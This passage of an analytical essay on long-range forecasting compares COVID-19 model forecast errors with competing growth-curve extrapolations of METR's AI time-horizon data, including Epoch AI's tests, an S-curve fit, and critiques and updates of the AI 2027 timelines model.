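Bowie and Friston also fitted the November 2023 model structure to data ending in September of four successive years, and each time forecast the next twelve months. The table gives the size of the error in the total since February 2020.

| Data up to September | Cases | Deaths | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 2021 | 50% | 15% | 31% |
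| 2022 | 64% | 12% | 57% |
| 2023 | 14% | 17% | 29% |

Cumulative totals hide forecast errors in the later years. If 200,000 people have already died and another 10,000 die in the forecast period, a forecast of 20,000 is twice the actual number but makes the total only about 5% too high. Even so, case forecasts for the second and third years were far off after twelve months, and some forecasts stayed inside their 90% intervals for only three months.

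This problem matters less for the first row, because most of the deaths up to October 2021 came after September 2020. Bowie and Friston attributed the forecast's accuracy to the absence of highly transmissible variants, but the twelve months it covered included the alpha wave, which the November 2020 model had missed, and the arrival of delta. The main difference is that the modellers had chosen the 2023 structure using data from the whole pandemic, including the months it was now supposed to forecast, and they acknowledged that this might explain the high accuracy. For the same reason, the model's 3% error in deaths after three months cannot fairly be compared with the average of 32% for six institutions that forecast without hindsight, and the modellers warned against reading too much into the comparison.

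### Why high evidence did not protect the forecasts

Bowie and Friston, who expected the model's structure to improve as more data arrived, say it can forecast a year ahead only if the epidemic's main features stay the same or change predictably. This limitation probably explains much of each error. The forecasts were too low before Omicron spread and too high after the model had adjusted to it, as one would expect if each projected recent conditions forward.

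It does not resolve the problem with the group's claim about evidence, because a good score on past data is informative about the future only if the future resembles the past. A model can avoid overfitting the first wave and still fail in the second because the virus has changed. The group's intervals were also too narrow because they came from a single model structure, a limitation that Bowie and Friston acknowledged.

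In Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*, David Dowdy, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, advised against projecting COVID-19 more than a few weeks ahead and said that anyone who did should make the great uncertainty clear. The forecast hubs mostly stopped at four weeks. Governments sometimes need longer forecasts, however, and models for those have to include the possibility of a new variant.

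The November 2020 model put the later transmission parameter at 0.27, with a 90% interval of 0.23 to 0.31. Alpha was roughly 50% more transmissible than earlier strains, which would have raised the parameter to about 0.41. Because alpha had barely begun to spread, the data neither supported such a jump nor ruled it out. Adding a parameter for a future jump, with a prior based on how quickly other viruses change, would have left the model evidence almost the same and made the winter forecast much wider, as the easing parameter did for England and Wales.

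## Comparing growth curves for AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress also extend short records a long way into the future. The best-known record comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves. The record runs from 2019 to spring 2026, yet people have used it to forecast events in the 2030s.

### METR's time horizons

METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. An AI system attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t:

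$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The parameter h is the *time horizon*, the length of task that the system completes half the time, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that h measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system works on them. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completes about a third, never completes another third, and sometimes completes the rest.

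The growth trend comes from a second fit, of the logarithm of h against release date. This fit uses only the systems that set a new record when they came out. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the new series had only 11 such systems, and the older series had 17. Each system's horizon is also uncertain. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the others.

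With so few points, the choice of starting year matters a great deal even if growth is exponential. The table extrapolates from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 using METR's three doubling times, counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Systems used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon in April 2026 | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 9 hours | 1.5 months |
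| Since 2023 | 131 days | 11 hours | 11 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 15 hours | 14 years |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR measured a time horizon of 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. All three forecasts for that month fall inside the interval, although the three forecasts for 2028 differ by a factor of more than 100.

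### Which parameters the task results support

METR's formula gives every AI system its own slope, β. In March 2026, METR compared this formula with alternatives by hiding one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on those tasks. A version with a single β for all systems predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information.

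Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, started from the single-slope version and added flexibility by letting difficulty follow a smooth curve in task length instead of a straight line in its logarithm. They used the same curve for all 26 AI systems. This improved the average score on all 12 of their held-out measures. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

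Dropping 25 slopes and adding one shared curve both improved predictions because each slope is fitted to only one system's results, while the shared curve is fitted to every system's. But Nguyen and Fithian tested predictions of success on tasks, not growth over time. They did not use release dates in their fits, and they do not challenge METR's exponential trend.

### Four growth curves that fit equally well

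In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Moss (2026) estimated the horizons and their growth together, using a Bayesian item-response model. Examiners use such models to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here, each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty tends to rise with the time people need to complete a task, but it varies between tasks of the same length.

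Ability then follows one of four curves over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The quadratic and the power law allow faster growth, and an S-curve levels off. Moss scored the curves by ELPD-LOO, the leave-one-out estimate of how well a model predicts new data, and the four scores differed by at most about 6. The table shows the average date, with a 95% interval, at which each curve reaches a horizon of one month and of 125 years. Forecasters have linked the 125-year horizon to AI that can fully replace programmers.

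| Curve | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as its prior, so the date can't be identified from these data. Moss warned that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

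The small differences in score are weaker evidence of a tie than they look. A gap of 6 would be decisive as a log Bayes factor, but leave-one-out scores depend little on the growth curve. Moss's model predicts a system's result on one task largely from its results on the other tasks, which already reveal its ability, so even a badly wrong curve could score well. Hiding the results of all the later systems and forecasting their abilities would be a more relevant test.

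Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably not fit the earlier trend well. He expected a straight line and a power law slightly faster than exponential to do best. Moss then refitted the four curves to all the data, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 of one another. The longer record showed a bend in 2024 that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss had considered a straight line with a break in it, the most obvious candidate, but did not fit one.

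METR's horizons for 80% success are also disputed. Moss estimated that they are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. In Moss's forecasts, the choice between the two ways of defining 80% success changes the forecast dates by one to two years, less than the choice between a straight line and a quadratic does.

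### Epoch AI's test on later systems

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares eight candidate curves, including one with a break, by testing them on later data. Epoch AI moved the forecast date forward one system at a time. Before seeing the results, it chose the average error over the next six months as its main score.

The group applied this test to four measures: its own index of general capability, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics scores, and WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. On the first three, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. Reasoning systems, which companies began to release in September 2024, work through a problem in many steps before answering. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as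 fast as the other.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. The test's limits may make it a poor match for recent training methods. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

This is good evidence that progress on the first three measures has not kept to one constant rate since 2023. It is weaker evidence for the two-line explanation, because for each measure several curves that speed up smoothly forecast about as well. Epoch AI also listed the split after reasoning systems had appeared, and a forecaster at the start of 2024, when the test on METR's data begins, had no reason to list it. The test covers six months, so it does not show which curve to trust for 2030. The three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on them.

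### An S-curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting systems, the latest from November 2025, and found that growth had begun to slow on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

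That comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons, both of which they acknowledged. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they measured errors in minutes, which the S-curve was fitted to minimise. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a horizon of 170 minutes counts about 1,800 times as much as a 10% error on one of 4 minutes, so a few systems from 2025 largely determine the fit.

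An S-curve of this form is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. The fit puts that point around June 2025, when METR's measurements were close to 100 minutes, so it implies a ceiling of roughly 200. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared, but the interval reached down to 110, so it didn't exclude that ceiling. The later measurement for Mythos Preview rules it out, because the lower end of its interval is 510 minutes. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the change raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, far too little to explain the difference.

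*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, 2021) shows that S-curves often fit past data well but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the turning point to well after it. Data from the growth phase contain little information about what will slow the growth. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a system's basic ability and one for reasoning. This model too predicts a plateau, but its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, which is later than METR's last published horizon. They did not present either model as a firm forecast. They argue more generally that the product of several technologies' S-curves can look exponential until new breakthroughs stop. Fits to past horizons cannot show whether another breakthrough is coming.

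### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI surpasses people during 2027. They called 2027 their most likely year and put their median dates somewhat later. They supported the story with a simulation that estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply.

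In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the simulation's code. About 40% of its probability went to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after time t is

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

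The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/α. With the simulation's central values of T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this happens after 45 months, whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond. The forecasters set α by hand and gave it no uncertainty, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

titotal then fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A simplified formula for the simulation's own curve had six parameters, and the full version had nine.

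The simulation also failed a check against the past. When run backwards, it implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI assistance had sped it up by 3% to 30%. This test works like a prior predictive check and needs no future data.

titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible argument behind it, to show how little the data points constrain the forecast. The table gives the dates when the curves reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder, measured as the horizon for 80% success.

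| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's own faster-than-exponential curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual speed-up | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a 10-hour ceiling | never | never |

Later measurements have narrowed the list. The highest 80% horizon METR had published by May 2026 was about 3.1 hours, for Mythos Preview, so the two fastest curves were far too fast. The long-run rate of one doubling every seven months was too slow. Starting from 15 minutes in February 2025, it gives about one hour by April 2026, below the 1.6-hour lower end of METR's interval. The 2024–25 rate of one doubling every 3.5 months gives about 3.6 hours. The S-curve is still consistent with these measurements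 because its ceiling is higher than anything METR has measured.

### The authors' reply

Eli Lifland, who built much of the simulation, and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward and agreed to correct several mistakes, but they defended the approach. They would have liked more empirical checks but said these were not feasible for a model that included every important factor. They argued that a forecaster should estimate the missing numbers by judgement instead of leaving the factors out. They considered their forecast the least bad one available and invited critics to build a better one.

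One example supports them. The simulation's write-up used an S-curve for scores on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, with a ceiling set by hand at 2.0. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fit put it close to the current score, as if progress had nearly ended. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when existing reference solutions score 1.0. That is a good use of outside knowledge, like fixing an incubation period from medical studies. (The code never used the fitted curve, however. The forecasters entered the date by hand.)

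The argument is weaker for the 10% speed-up per doubling. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, and defended it by saying that going from a 100-year to a 1,000-year horizon feels easier than going from one day to ten. Nobody has data on that, so judgement is unavoidable, but it doesn't justify a single fixed value. Lifland's next version gave α a range. Together with other changes, this made his central estimate about two years later.

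### Simple models beside the full one

The AI Futures Project later replaced its simulation with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Kwa published an eight-parameter version for METR (2026), using deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast for when AI would automate more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. Kwa expected present trends to produce extremely powerful AI even without the full automation of coding that drives the larger model's faster forecasts.

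In August the project made a smaller comparison itself. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a three-parameter model and reported that it gave results similar to the full one. It forecasts the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would give up its human programmers before giving up AI for coding. If AI now makes programmers U₀ times as fast, and the excess over 1 doubles every D months, the time until the speed-up reaches U is

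$$D \log_2\frac{U - 1}{U_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's central values were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final speed-up of 20. These give 21 months, or May 2028. Changing only the present speed-up to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives September 2027. Changing it to 1.04, Kokotajlo's lower bound, gives spring 2030. The short formula makes it obvious that the present speed-up matters, which is hard to see in a model with 33 parameters. The formula's agreement with the full model only modestly supports either, since the same people supplied the inputs to both.

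The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

### The forecast of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The update relied mainly on a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI, in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65%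 chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. An observation that far into a model's tail suggests that either the observation or the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible faults in the model without reaching a firm conclusion.

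They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result depends on the few simulations in the tail of the old priors, usually the part forecasters have thought about least. METR's estimate is also rough, with overall progress at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Assuming the same 80% share, that range implies an AI contribution of roughly 1.2 to 2.4. Matching the simulations to other values in that range would show how much the February 2027 date depends on the choice of 1.7.

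### Claims that data can settle

Scoring old forecasts has been more informative than comparing how well curves fit the data. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress had been faster than his own March 2025 forecasts, which assumed that existing trends would continue.

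Comparisons on held-out data can settle whether progress has sped up, whether a proposed ceiling is too low, and which curve forecasts best six months ahead. They could eventually distinguish exponential growth from faster growth, but METR's tasks are now too short for that. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Moss's curves differ most at time horizons of months and years. New tasks of that length, with measured human completion times, would help distinguish the curves more than another analysis of the existing data.

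Other inputs rest on priors because the historical data contain no examples of them. Different forecasters have estimated that automated programming corresponds to a time horizon of 1.5 months, 10 years or 125 years, and fitting a growth curve to the horizons cannot show which estimate is right. It also cannot show how strongly automated research will speed up further research, or when the next advance as large as reasoning will come.
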